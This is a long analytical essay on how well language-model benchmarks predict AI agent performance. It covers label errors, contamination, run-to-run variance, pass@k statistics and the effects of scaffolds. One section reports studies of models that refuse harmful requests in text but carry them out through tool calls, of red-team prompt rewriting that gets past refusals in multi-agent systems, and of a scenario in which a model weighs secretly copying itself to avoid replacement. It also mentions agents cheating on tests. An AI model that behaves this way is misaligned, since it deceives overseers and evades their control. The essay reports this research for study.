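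In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) worked with 29 experts to review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. They found that 53% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to, and 16% gave any estimate of uncertainty or ran a statistical test. These percentages are approximate, because reviewers agreed only moderately when two of them read the same paper. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review. The researchers use GSM8K to illustrate construct validity, or how well a score supports claims about the ability a test is supposed to measure. They consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school maths, but are more cautious about treating it as a test of general logical reasoning.

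The choice of questions is a particular problem for anyone building an agent. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and about 12% took all their questions from readily available datasets. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a maths exam taken without calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A good score is therefore a poor guide to how a model handles larger numbers. This matters for an agent that calculates airline refunds, because it has to use whatever numbers are on the tickets.

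Tests can also differ from agent use in how the model answers. El Filali and Bedar explain that testers often score multiple-choice tests such as MMLU by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to "A", "B" and the other options, without having it write an answer. This method takes little compute and is repeatable, but it can overestimate what the model can do. An agent has to write out its tool calls in full and in the right format.

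An average score also hides errors that cluster on one kind of question. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, asked models which of two events in a passage happened second. Three of them, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, chose the first event more than 85% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up division results that were already whole numbers, and did so 20% of the time when the result was prime.

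These models are old, and newer ones may not share those faults, but clustered errors are a problem for any forecast based on an average. Suppose a model always fails on one kind of question, which makes up 1% of a benchmark, and never fails on anything else. It scores 99%. If a single wrong step ruins a task, an agent built on this model will fail every task that includes that kind of question and complete all the others. The independent-step formula would predict a 37% success rate for 100-step tasks in both groups.

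### Wrong labels and memorised answers

Some of the ten errors may come from mistakes in the test. By early 2025, models scored around 95% on many older benchmarks, and developers tended to attribute the remaining errors to faulty questions and move on to harder tests. Vendrow and colleagues checked this on samples from 15 such benchmarks. They ran several models on every question, read each question that at least one model got wrong, corrected wrong answers in the key and removed unclear questions.

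In a sample of 300 questions from GSM8K, they removed 26 and corrected the answer to one. One of the removed questions has ten cattle stalls in its first sentence and twenty a little later. On average, the models made 10.1 errors on the original sample and 5.2 on the cleaned one. The developers were therefore about half right, but the faulty questions had been hiding real failures. (The check could not find wrong labels that every model happened to match, so even the cleaned sets, which Vendrow and colleagues call platinum benchmarks, may contain some errors.)

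If faulty labels caused all ten of the model's errors, its accuracy per step and its chance of completing 100 steps are both 100%. If they caused none, its chance of completing 100 steps is 37%. Benchmark authors and developers have usually lost interest in a test by the time scores pass 95%, which is when small errors in the labels start to matter for forecasts about agents.

Training-data contamination, in which test questions or close copies of them are in the text a model learned from, makes the model look better than it is. Suppose a model gets ten of 1,000 test questions wrong, but half of the questions were in its training data and it remembers all of those answers. Its ten errors then fall among the other 500 questions, so its accuracy on new questions is 98% rather than 99%, and its chance of completing 100 new steps without an error is 13%.

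Bean and colleagues think contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith. They report that models did significantly worse on newly written questions similar to those in GSM8K, which probably means contamination had raised the earlier scores. They add that even without leaked questions, developers' methods can gradually come to suit a popular benchmark in particular, because developers keep the techniques that raise scores on it.

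An agent with web access can also find the answers during the test. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* warns that the agent may come across the original dataset, or a site that has reposted part of it, so testers have to keep adding to a list of blocked sites. Keeping the questions out of the training data is therefore not enough to protect an agent test.

### Prompts, settings and providers

A benchmark score also depends on how the tester ran the model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared four popular software packages for running GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. Each package used a different prompt, and their default temperatures, which control the randomness of the model's output, ranged from 0 to 1.

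When Epoch AI ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on GPQA with different prompts and temperatures, the model's average score ranged from 74% to 80%. Epoch AI found that these differences were not statistically significant, because the test has too few questions and scores varied by about as much when it repeated the same set-up. (It puts the standard error of its own GPQA scores at around 2 to 3 points.) It also found that developers' published GPQA scores agree with independent runs. For modern reasoning models on simple tests, then, the wording of the prompt seems to matter much less than it used to.

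The company that hosts the model affects its score much more. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes Epoch AI's results for the open model GLM-4.6 through 15 providers. The model scored around 80% through the best provider and below 40% through the worst. Some providers returned empty or truncated answers, set lower limits on answer length than advertised, or refused requests when traffic was heavy. Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times, then counted them as wrong. Some of the "wrong" answers were therefore never given, so the gap doesn't show that the model knew less at one company than at another.

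A single empty reply from the model can make an agent fail its whole task. If 1% of a provider's replies are empty and the scaffold doesn't retry them, about 63% of runs with 100 calls will contain at least one. The interface a program uses to call the model can also have a large effect. MiniMax, a model developer, reports that scores on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, differed by 23 percentage points between its own interface and the standard one.

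An agent's input changes at every step and varies with the scaffold, so testing the model with one clean prompt template covers very little of what it will read as an agent.

### Models that refuse in words and act anyway

Safety research compares models and agents most directly, because researchers can give both the same harmful request. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models and found cases in all of them where the model refused a request in its written reply while carrying it out with a tool call. They still found 219 such cases when the system prompt stressed safety. These results establish that the failure is widespread across models, but not how often to expect it.

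*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) used 2,304 prompts to measure how often models make unsafe tool calls for requests they refuse in chat. The highest rate was 66%. How often a model refused in chat was a poor guide to the safety of its tool calls. In four of the five models, the internal signal associated with refusal was weaker when the model was choosing an action. But restoring the signal prevented only a minority of the unsafe calls in four of the models, so there must be other causes.

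Teaching a model to refuse in words sometimes makes its tool calls safer. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes a small pilot in which researchers trained models on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals, along with 80 ordinary requests. Three combinations of model and training method made fewer harmful calls and kept their normal behaviour, but Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped using the tool even for harmless requests. A test of written refusals alone could have missed this loss of tool use.

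*Mind the Gap* (Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared attacks on a bare model, gpt-oss-20b, with attacks on a system built from it. In the system, six agents worked together to analyze an online shop's sales. The researchers' software, AgentSeer, divided one session into 29 actions, each a single call to the model with everything in its context at that moment. The researchers started with 38 harmful requests that the bare model refused when asked directly. A second model then rewrote each request over four rounds to get past the refusal, which worked for 15 of the 38, or 39%.

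The researchers inserted those 15 successful prompts into the 29 recorded contexts. On average, the prompts worked about 57% of the time as user messages and 40% as tool results. Success rates for individual contexts ranged from 13% to 87%. Some of the drop from the bare model may be chance, since a prompt that works once may not work again. A companion paper, also called *Mind the Gap*, added tests of Gemini 2.0 Flash. Prompts that had succeeded against the bare version of that model worked only 28% of the time as user messages.

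Wicaksono and colleagues also took 15 requests that had failed against the bare model and rewrote them using the agent's context. The rewritten requests succeeded on average 46% of the time in contexts involving a tool call and 37% of the time in the others. They describe this difference of nine percentage points as 24% higher vulnerability, which is a relative figure.

These results are weaker evidence than they appear that agents are easier to attack than models. Against the agent, the attacker had five rounds instead of four and could try each request in 29 contexts instead of one. When the researchers reused their successful prompts in the same contexts, the prompts were 50% to 80% less effective, so luck probably played a large part in the original successes. The variation between contexts is the more useful finding, because a developer can't tell from the bare model's single figure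 of 39% which of the 29 calls most needs protection.

### Asking a model what it would do

Many safety tests describe a situation and ask the model what it would do or which action is right, rather than having it act. In one, the model plays a babysitter and must choose between exposing the child to something potentially lethal and keeping the child safe and entertained.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that a model's answers to questionnaires are not good evidence of how an agent will behave. To use them as evidence, one must assume both that the model's answers carry over to its behaviour inside a scaffold and that its behaviour carries over from one situation to another. They focus on the first assumption and identify four differences between answering questions and acting.

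A model answering a questionnaire gets different inputs from an agent doing a task. In one example, the model reads that its company will replace it tomorrow with a version that has had more safety training, and that it could secretly copy itself. It must then say whether it would. An agent in that position would see colleagues arranging lunch, a fire-safety policy, a cheerful email about an upgrade and a folder of deployment files, and would have to work out for itself that any of it was important. The outputs differ too. The model gives a single answer, but the agent would have to make the copy through a series of commands, each of which might look harmless, and it would see the result of each command before choosing the next. The agent's scaffold also changes how the model processes information, by giving it memory and prompting it to plan and reason.

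Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite two studies as evidence that these differences matter. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that models that usually refused harmful requests in chat often carried them out as agents. MacDiarmid and colleagues applied standard safety training to a misaligned model, which then behaved well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that the evidence is preliminary and that the question is still open.

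They argue convincingly against taking a model's answers at face value, but less convincingly against using questionnaires at all. Models that give worse answers might also behave worse as agents, and only experiments can settle whether they do. Developers build scaffolds so that models can act, and would do so even if the results were perfectly predictable. This undermines their suggestion that there would be little reason to develop scaffolds if a model's answers already revealed the effects of scaffolds.

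In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b find its way through a maze drawn in text. In three failures they describe, the model chose to move in a blocked direction, but correctly reported that it was blocked when asked in a separate call. Three cases can't establish a rate, but the researchers also estimated, over 3,194 decisions, how much worse the model's move was than the best move given the information they could decode from its internal activity. On their scale, this gap averaged 0.47 when the model had to act immediately and 0.27 when it reasoned first. Even with reasoning, a test of the model's knowledge would have overestimated how well it acted.

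### Do better predictors make better agents?

Models that do well on single-answer tests tend to do well as agents too, as the comparison of AgentVQA with simulated environments suggested. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index relies on this tendency. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index places 264 models on a single scale using results from 59 benchmarks, which include single-answer tests such as GPQA Diamond and agent tests such as SWE-bench Verified and APEX-Agents. A single scale would be of little use if the two kinds of test ranked models in unrelated ways. But one can fit a scale to almost any set of scores, so the index alone doesn't prove that the relationship is strong.

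The simplest way to describe such a relationship is a latent factor model, in which

score of model m on benchmark b = μ_b + λ_b · θ_m + e_mb

Here θ_m is the model's general ability, μ_b is how easy the benchmark is, λ_b is how strongly its scores depend on general ability, and e_mb is everything else. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses this kind of statistical model to explain two requirements for a valid set of tests. Tests of the same ability should correlate with one another (convergent validity), and the correlations should distinguish that ability from others (discriminant validity). If all benchmarks correlate with one another, a high GPQA score is evidence that a model is generally strong, but not specific evidence about its ability to act.

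Predictor scores can also correlate strongly with agent scores across models and still give a poor estimate for any one agent, because that agent's e_mb may be large. Suppose the correlation is 0.9 and agent scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across models. The predictor score then accounts for 81% of the variance in agent scores, but the prediction errors still have a standard deviation of 20 × √(1 − 0.81), or about 9 points. An agent with a predicted success rate of 50% could easily have a true rate anywhere from 33% to 67%.

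The correlation between predictor scores and agent scores also shrinks when the models are similar. If the predictor scores are a quarter as spread out as in the full set, and the errors stay the same size, the correlation falls from 0.9 to about 0.46. Developers choosing an agent are usually in this position because they are comparing models of similar ability. Single-answer tests are useful for narrowing a long list of models, but choosing among those that remain requires running them as agents.

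Some important properties of agents may depend very little on general ability. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) tested whether nine models could recognise risky actions and whether they avoided them when working as agents. The gap between the two had almost no correlation with the models' general capability (−0.06), and it persisted in the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. With only nine models, the study could have missed even a fairly strong relationship, and all nine are now well behind the best models. But until someone finds such a relationship, developers have no good reason to assume that the highest-scoring model is also the most likely to avoid the risks it recognises.

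## Variation between runs, and how many runs and tasks are needed

A developer who compares two agents on the same tasks has to decide whether the gap between their scores is real. Most papers report only one run of each task, so a small gap could be due to chance. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran the same agents many times to measure how much their scores vary by chance.

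### The same agent, ten times

The researchers tested three open models on the 500 GitHub issues of SWE-bench Verified. The models were Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (Qwen3-32B with further training as a coding agent) and Devstral-2, a larger coding model from Mistral. Each model worked in two scaffolds. One, nano-agent, is a minimal program that the researchers wrote themselves, so they could be sure that none of the models had trained in it. The other, R2E-Gym, has more features, and DeepSWE-preview's developers had used it for training. The researchers ran each combination at the temperature the model's developers recommend and again at temperature 0, for a total of 12 configurations. Ten runs of each configuration produced 60,000 trajectories with 1.88 million tool calls.

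The best and worst scores from ten runs of the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. The standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

If a single run's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1 points. The scores of two identical agents, each run once, would differ by at least 2 points about a third of the time, and by at least 3 points about one time in six. Many papers claim improvements of this size from one run.

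Bjarnason and colleagues expect the variation to grow as tasks get longer. For tasks that an agent either passes or fails, though, there is a limit. Let ρᵢ be the chance that the agent solves task i. If the tasks succeed or fail independently, the standard deviation of one run's score over n tasks is

√(Σᵢ ρᵢ(1 − ρᵢ)) / n ≤ 0.5/√n

The limit for 500 tasks is 2.2 points, the same as for 500 exam questions, however many steps each task takes. Longer tasks can add noise only by making more outcomes unpredictable. The number of tasks matters more, since the limit rises to 4.7 points on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and 7.1 on its 50 airline tasks.

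The three models are also much weaker than the best models of 2026. If an agent solves 95% of 500 tasks, its score can have a standard deviation of at most about 1 point, so this study's figures probably overstate the noise in the strongest agents' scores on this benchmark. The figures may understate the noise on harder benchmarks with fewer tasks.

### Why temperature 0 does not remove the variation

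At each step, a language model calculates a score for every token it could write next. At temperature 0, the software always picks the token with the highest score, so the output should be the same every time if the scores are the same.

Computers round numbers as they add, so the order of addition can affect the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The order in which a chip adds up a model's numbers can depend on the hardware and on how many other requests the chip is handling. Differences this small rarely matter, but they can change which token the software picks when two are almost tied. The model's input then differs slightly at every later step.

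In one pair of runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B had to change how a component of the web framework Django steps through pages of results. The two runs' reasoning was identical for the first 93 tokens. At the 94th, one run began a sentence about searching for the component, and the other began one about checking the source code. The first run searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

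For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, pairs of runs typically first differed at token 5 at the recommended temperature and at token 56 at temperature 0. Across the models, the first difference usually came within the first few percent of the trajectory. An early difference can change the result, as it did in the Django case, but these figures don't measure how often that happens, because two runs can word their reasoning differently and both succeed.

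Setting the temperature to 0 didn't make the scores steadier. The standard deviation stayed the same in two of the six combinations of model and scaffold and rose in four, though the rises may be chance, since ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. It did lower DeepSWE-preview's average in nano-agent from 31.4% to 20.4%, while Devstral-2's hardly moved. A tester who sets the temperature to 0 for a cleaner comparison may therefore end up comparing agents at a setting nobody would use.

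### What an average hides

Researchers usually report pass@1, the chance that one attempt at a task succeeds, averaged over the tasks. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed.

Suppose the tester runs each of n tasks m times, and the agent succeeds cᵢ times on task i. The standard estimators are

pass@k = (1/n) Σᵢ [1 − C(m − cᵢ, k) / C(m, k)]

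pass^k = (1/n) Σᵢ C(cᵢ, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. Both formulas look at every possible set of k runs and count the sets that qualify. For a task that the agent solved in six of ten runs, there are 252 ways to choose five runs. Six of these contain only successes, which gives a pass^5 of 2.4%. There are only four failures, so every set of five contains a success, and pass@5 is 100%.

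Milletarì and Kundu (2026) show in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that raising the observed success rate to the kth power gives too high a pass^k on average, because lucky results raise the estimate more than equally unlucky ones lower it. For the same task, this method would give a pass^5 of 7.8%. Milletarì and Kundu also warn that an observed rate of zero does not mean the true rate is zero. An agent that fails a task ten times out of ten could still have a success chance of up to about 26%.

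Two imaginary agents show why the extra measures are useful. Agent A always solves the same 60% of tasks and never solves the rest, while agent B solves each task 60% of the time.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 60% | 60% |
| pass@5 | 60% | 99% |
| pass^5 | 60% | 7.8% |

A programmer who can test each solution and keep one that works would do better with agent B. An airline would probably prefer agent A, because it could learn which requests the agent can't handle and send those to its staff. The airline also can't use B's retries, since an agent that has wrongly cancelled a ticket may not get a second attempt.

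Real agents fall somewhere between solving the same tasks on every run and being equally likely to solve every task. At its recommended temperature in R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview solved an average of 34.4% of tasks per attempt (pass@1), 52.9% in at least one of five attempts (pass@5) and 15.5% in all five (pass^5). If it had solved the same tasks every time, all three figures would be 34.4%. If it had a 34.4% chance of solving each task on every attempt, pass@5 would be about 88% and pass^5 about 0.5%. Devstral-2 in nano-agent was more consistent, with a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%. The largest gain from allowing five attempts instead of one was 24.9 points, for Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym at temperature 0.

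#### A steady score from an unsteady agent

A combined score can look stable even when the agent isn't. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) tests coding assistants on 16 scenarios, each with a neutral and a mildly rude simulated user, for a total of 32 cases. The researchers ran one agent, built on the model GLM-5.1, five times. Its quality index averaged 67.28 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 0.94. They take this as a sign that their small test is stable.

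The individual cases were much less stable. The agent passed the automatic checks in all five runs on 15 of them, failed in all five on one, and had mixed results on the other 16. Its average pass rate was 72.5%, but it passed 47% of the cases every time and 97% at least once. If the cases vary independently, these counts imply that the pass rate has a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points between runs. The index varies less because it averages the pass rate with five scores from a language-model judge. Podivilov and colleagues attribute 60.5% of the index's variation to the automatic checks. They describe the unstable cases as a small set, although these cases make up half of the test.

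In SaaS-Bench, the test on real business software, Shi and colleagues gave four models three attempts at each task. They restored the software to the same starting state before every attempt, so changes left over from earlier attempts can't explain the differences between them. The best of three attempts earned about 8 points more partial credit than a single attempt. A company could benefit from the higher score only if it could tell which attempt was best and undo the other two.

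Full completions on the same benchmark are so rare that chance can easily change the models' ranking. GPT-5.4 completed four of the 106 tasks and GPT-5.5 completed two, even though GPT-5.5 earned more partial credit. The 95% interval for four successes in 106 tasks runs from roughly 1% to 9%, which includes both models' completion rates.

#### Better coverage or better consistency

Repeated runs can also show whether a new version solves more tasks or solves the same tasks more reliably. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen-3.8-27b before and after reinforcement learning on about 500 tasks from five kinds of business. Its average success rate rose in all five, by 3.9 to 14.5 points. But when one success in five attempts was enough, the difference between the versions was no longer statistically significant, and with 20 attempts they were almost equal. The new version's pass^k, the chance that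 all k attempts succeed, was higher. Training had mostly made the agent more consistent on tasks it could already solve sometimes, and had enabled it to solve few new ones.

The averages also hid tasks that got worse. On 104 banking-support tasks, the success rate rose from 47.9% to 62.4%, but the new version did worse on 28 of them. Some of those declines will be noise, since the difference was statistically clear on only 46 tasks, counting gains and losses together. A bank that relied on the old version for one of the 28 would want to know about the decline before switching.

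### Differences between tasks and differences between attempts

An agent's score is uncertain because its attempts vary and because the benchmark contains only some of the tasks it might meet. Milletarì and Kundu separate these two sources. Suppose the tasks are a random sample from a larger population, and τ² is the variance of the agent's success chance across that population. With n tasks and m attempts at each, the variance of the average score is

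Var(score) = τ²/n + E[ρ(1 − ρ)]/(nm)

The term with τ² comes from differences between tasks, and the second term comes from differences between attempts. Running more attempts per task shrinks only the second term, while adding tasks shrinks both.

The published figures for DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym allow a rough split of the variance into differences between tasks and differences between attempts at the same task. The standard deviation between runs of 500 tasks is 1.5 points, which implies that the average variance between attempts at the same task, E[ρ(1 − ρ)], is 500 × 0.015², or about 0.11. The total variance of one attempt at a randomly chosen task is 0.344 × 0.656, or about 0.23, so differences between tasks account for the remaining 0.11, about half. When the score is used to estimate performance on the wider population of tasks, its standard error is 2.1 points with one run and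 1.6 with ten. It would still be 1.5 points with unlimited runs on the same 500 tasks.

The right measure of uncertainty depends on the claim. If a tester claims only that an agent scores 34% on these 500 tasks, the uncertainty comes from variation between attempts, and enough repeats can make it as small as the tester likes. To claim that the agent solves about 34% of GitHub issues like these, the tester must also include the variation between tasks.

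A tester who counts every attempt as a separate task will be overconfident about how the agent performs on the wider population of tasks. Milletarì and Kundu simulate an agent making 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks. Treating the 400 results as independent gives a standard error of 2.5 points, but grouping them by task gives 7.3 points.

The formula also shows how to divide a fixed budget between new tasks and repeats. If new tasks cost no more than repeats, a tester with 500 attempts gets the best estimate of average performance by trying 500 different tasks once each. With DeepSWE-preview's figures, making ten attempts at each of 50 tasks instead would raise the standard error from 2.1 to 5.0 points. But trying each task only once doesn't show how consistently the agent performs on the same task.

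All of this assumes that the tasks are a random sample, but few benchmarks use one. Several GitHub issues from one project may be hard for the same reason, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated issues. As Milletarì and Kundu point out, more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative choice of tasks.

### How many runs it takes to detect a gap

To find out how many runs a comparison needs, a tester chooses the smallest gap worth detecting, Δ, and the acceptable chances of error. With a standard deviation of σ between runs, each agent needs

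m ≥ 2 · ((z₁ + z₂) · σ/Δ)²

runs of the whole benchmark. Here z₁ is 1.96 for the usual 5% risk of declaring a gap where there is none, and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance (called 80% power) of detecting a real gap. With σ = 1.5 and Δ = 2 points,

m ≥ 2 · (2.80 × 0.75)² ≈ 8.8

so each agent needs nine runs, or 18 in total. On SWE-bench Verified that means 9,000 trajectories. Bjarnason and colleagues give the number of runs per agent for the lowest, median and highest standard deviations they observed:

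| Gap to detect | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. The formula treats σ as known, so a tester who estimates it from a few runs should add one or two more runs.

Some differences between scaffolds are so large that one run in each is enough to detect them. Devstral-2, for example, scored 63.5% in nano-agent and 34.9% in R2E-Gym.

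With nine runs, a tester can tell which agent is better on the benchmark's 500 tasks, but not necessarily which is better on the wider population of tasks. Suppose agent B's success chance is 2 points higher than agent A's on average, but the difference varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points. Even with unlimited runs, the average difference on a random sample of 500 tasks has a standard error of 0.9 points. A test at the usual 5% level would then detect B's advantage only about 60% of the time, and the tester would need more tasks to improve on that.

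### The shortage of long tasks

The longest tasks are the scarcest. METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite, introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks, but only five take a skilled person 16 hours or more. METR has measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The lengths of the other 26 are estimates, and if those estimates are too high, an agent's time horizon will be too.

Suppose an agent solves three of the five longest tasks. The exact 95% interval for its success rate on tasks like these is about 15% to 95%. If it solves all five, the interval is 48% to 100%, so even a perfect result isn't enough to conclude that the agent succeeds more than half the time. Repeating the same five tasks would help little. If the agent's chance of success varies between long tasks as much as DeepSWE-preview's did between GitHub issues, the standard error would still be about 15 points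 however many times the agent attempted them.

METR's curve also uses the shorter tasks, so the estimate doesn't rest on five tasks alone. But finding the 50% time horizon requires tasks the agent usually fails as well as tasks it usually solves. An agent with an 80% chance of solving each of the five longest tasks would solve all five about 33% of the time, and an agent with a 99% chance on each would do so about 95% of the time. Solving all five is therefore evidence against a low time horizon, but it doesn't put an upper limit on the estimate.

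Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, after the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy." The top of the interval is about 13 times the bottom, a difference equal to 15 months of progress if time horizons double every four months.

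*Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* (The Decoder, December 2025) reports that METR's estimate for that model was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an upper confidence limit of more than 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited data. When METR moved to the larger suite the next month, it re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had already measured. METR (2026) reports that the new estimates generally fell within the old confidence intervals, but because those intervals are so wide, this is only weak evidence that the old estimates were accurate.

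METR says on its page of current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite. Almost no results constrain the fitted curve beyond that length, so the estimate depends heavily on whether one assumes METR's logistic curve, the half-life model or some other shape. The estimate can also shift depending on whether runs in which the agent cheated are counted as successes or failures.

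METR updated its measurements in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report. The 16-hour limit therefore applies to the older suite. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports second-hand from The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months.

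If that doubling time is right, making a suite's tasks twice as long extends its useful life by less than four months. Measuring human times for such tasks is also slow and expensive. At $150 an hour, the rate METR assumed in a separate cost study, one person's attempt at a 40-hour task costs $6,000. Three attempts at each of 30 such tasks would cost $540,000, and some attempts would fail and give no completion time. This may be why so many of the task lengths in the older suite are estimates.

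### What repeated runs cost

Each run in the SWE-bench study made an average of about 31 tool calls. Qwen3-32B and DeepSWE-preview together used about 3,500 hours on A100 graphics chips, or roughly 44 hours for each pass through the 500 tasks. Nine passes by each of two such agents would take about 790 hours and cost around $1,600, assuming a price of $2 an hour. Detecting a 1-point gap would take about 3,150 hours and cost $6,300. Bjarnason and colleagues acknowledge that repeats are a burden for groups with little computing power, but argue that decisions based on noise cost more in the long run.

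Agents that do research cost far more to test. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a 2026 study in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. METR allowed each run up to $10,000 for the agent and its experiments. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but careful checks showed their gains were random noise. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. Running two agents nine times each at the full budget would cost $180,000 for this task alone.

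Open-ended tasks can also require people's time. In one task in METR's November update, models designed new evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and judged none useful. Each repeat of a task like this needs another round of expert reading, and cheaper computing doesn't lower the cost of that reading.

A laboratory that tests its own model can cover these costs more easily than an outside evaluator who pays for every call, so the organisations best able to repeat a test often have a commercial interest in the result. A university group can check a claimed 5-point improvement on a coding benchmark, but it may be unable to check a 1-point improvement, or any result from a test that costs thousands of dollars a run.

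Testers can save some money by repeating the unpredictable tasks more often. For a fixed benchmark and a fixed total number of runs, the error in the average is smallest when each task gets runs in proportion to √(ρ(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the agent's chance of solving that task. A task that the agent solves half the time should get about 2.3 times as many runs as one that it solves 95% of the time. Testers have to estimate ρ from a few initial runs, and the estimate can be far off, since an agent that passes five times out of five may still have only a 50% chance of success. They also have to average the results within each task before averaging across tasks, because pooling all the runs would give the unpredictable tasks too much weight.

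## Separating the model from its scaffold, tools and budget

An agent that scores higher than another over repeated runs of a benchmark doesn't necessarily have the better language model, because the agents may also differ in their scaffolds, their tools and how long the tester lets them work. Even if the tester runs both models in the same scaffold, the result may not hold in another one.

### When a new scaffold reverses the ranking

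Suppose a tester runs two models in two scaffolds and gets these invented success rates:

| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 55% |
| Model B | 60% | 65% |
| A's lead | +10 points | −10 points |

Model A might be good at writing terminal commands, which scaffold 1 relies on, while model B might be better with the editing tools in scaffold 2. A tester would then find that A beats B using only scaffold 1 and the opposite using only scaffold 2, and either result would be correct for the agents tested. The average scores don't show this difference because each model averages 62.5% across the two scaffolds.

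An interaction effect is the amount by which the effect of one part depends on another. Here it is

(A₁ − B₁) − (A₂ − B₂) = (70 − 60) − (55 − 65) = 20 points

If B had scored 45% in scaffold 2, that scaffold would lower both scores by 15 points, so A would lead by 10 points in both scaffolds and the interaction would be zero. If B had scored 50%, A's lead would shrink from 10 points to 5. That would be an interaction without a reversal.

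An interaction is harder to measure than a single score because it combines four scores, each with its own noise. Bjarnason and colleagues found a median standard deviation of 1.5 points on SWE-bench Verified. If each score comes from one run with that standard deviation, the interaction has a standard deviation of 3 points.

Their results include an interaction between model and scaffold far larger than that. Devstral-2 led DeepSWE-preview by 32 points in nano-agent, but by only half a point in R2E-Gym, the scaffold in which DeepSWE-preview had trained.

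Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15, the largest differences it saw. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) compared the four scaffolds included in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The choice of scaffold moved one model's average score by as much as 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1 and changed the ranking of the models.

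### When the scaffold does the work

A scaffold can also hide the differences between models. Zhang and colleagues found this in ComtradeBench, a benchmark in which agents collect trade records from an unreliable data service. The standard scaffold retried failed requests, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the result, so the model had almost nothing to decide. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a fixed script with no language model scored 96.8. When the researchers ran seven models in this scaffold, all submitted identical data, so no grader could have told them apart.

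The researchers then left those decisions to the models and graded the submitted records against the correct ones. Scores now ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B. The zeros may exaggerate how badly the weakest models handled the unreliable service, because each model also had to write out the whole cleaned set of records and could fail at that alone. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a benchmark can measure a model's ability to make certain decisions only if the scaffold leaves those decisions to the model; otherwise the score describes the whole system.

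Tools can change an agent's behaviour more than instructions do. In the scientific tasks of Wiedmann and colleagues, the strongest instruction to verify answers raised the share of runs that checked answers against reference data from 19% to only 22%. Adding a tool that scored the agent's current answer roughly tripled that share and raised both tested models' scores on every task. The tool had access to the reference solution, so a real user's checking tool would probably help less. Still, a comparison between an agent with such a tool and one without would largely measure the tool's effect.

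### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, September 2026) gave two best scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

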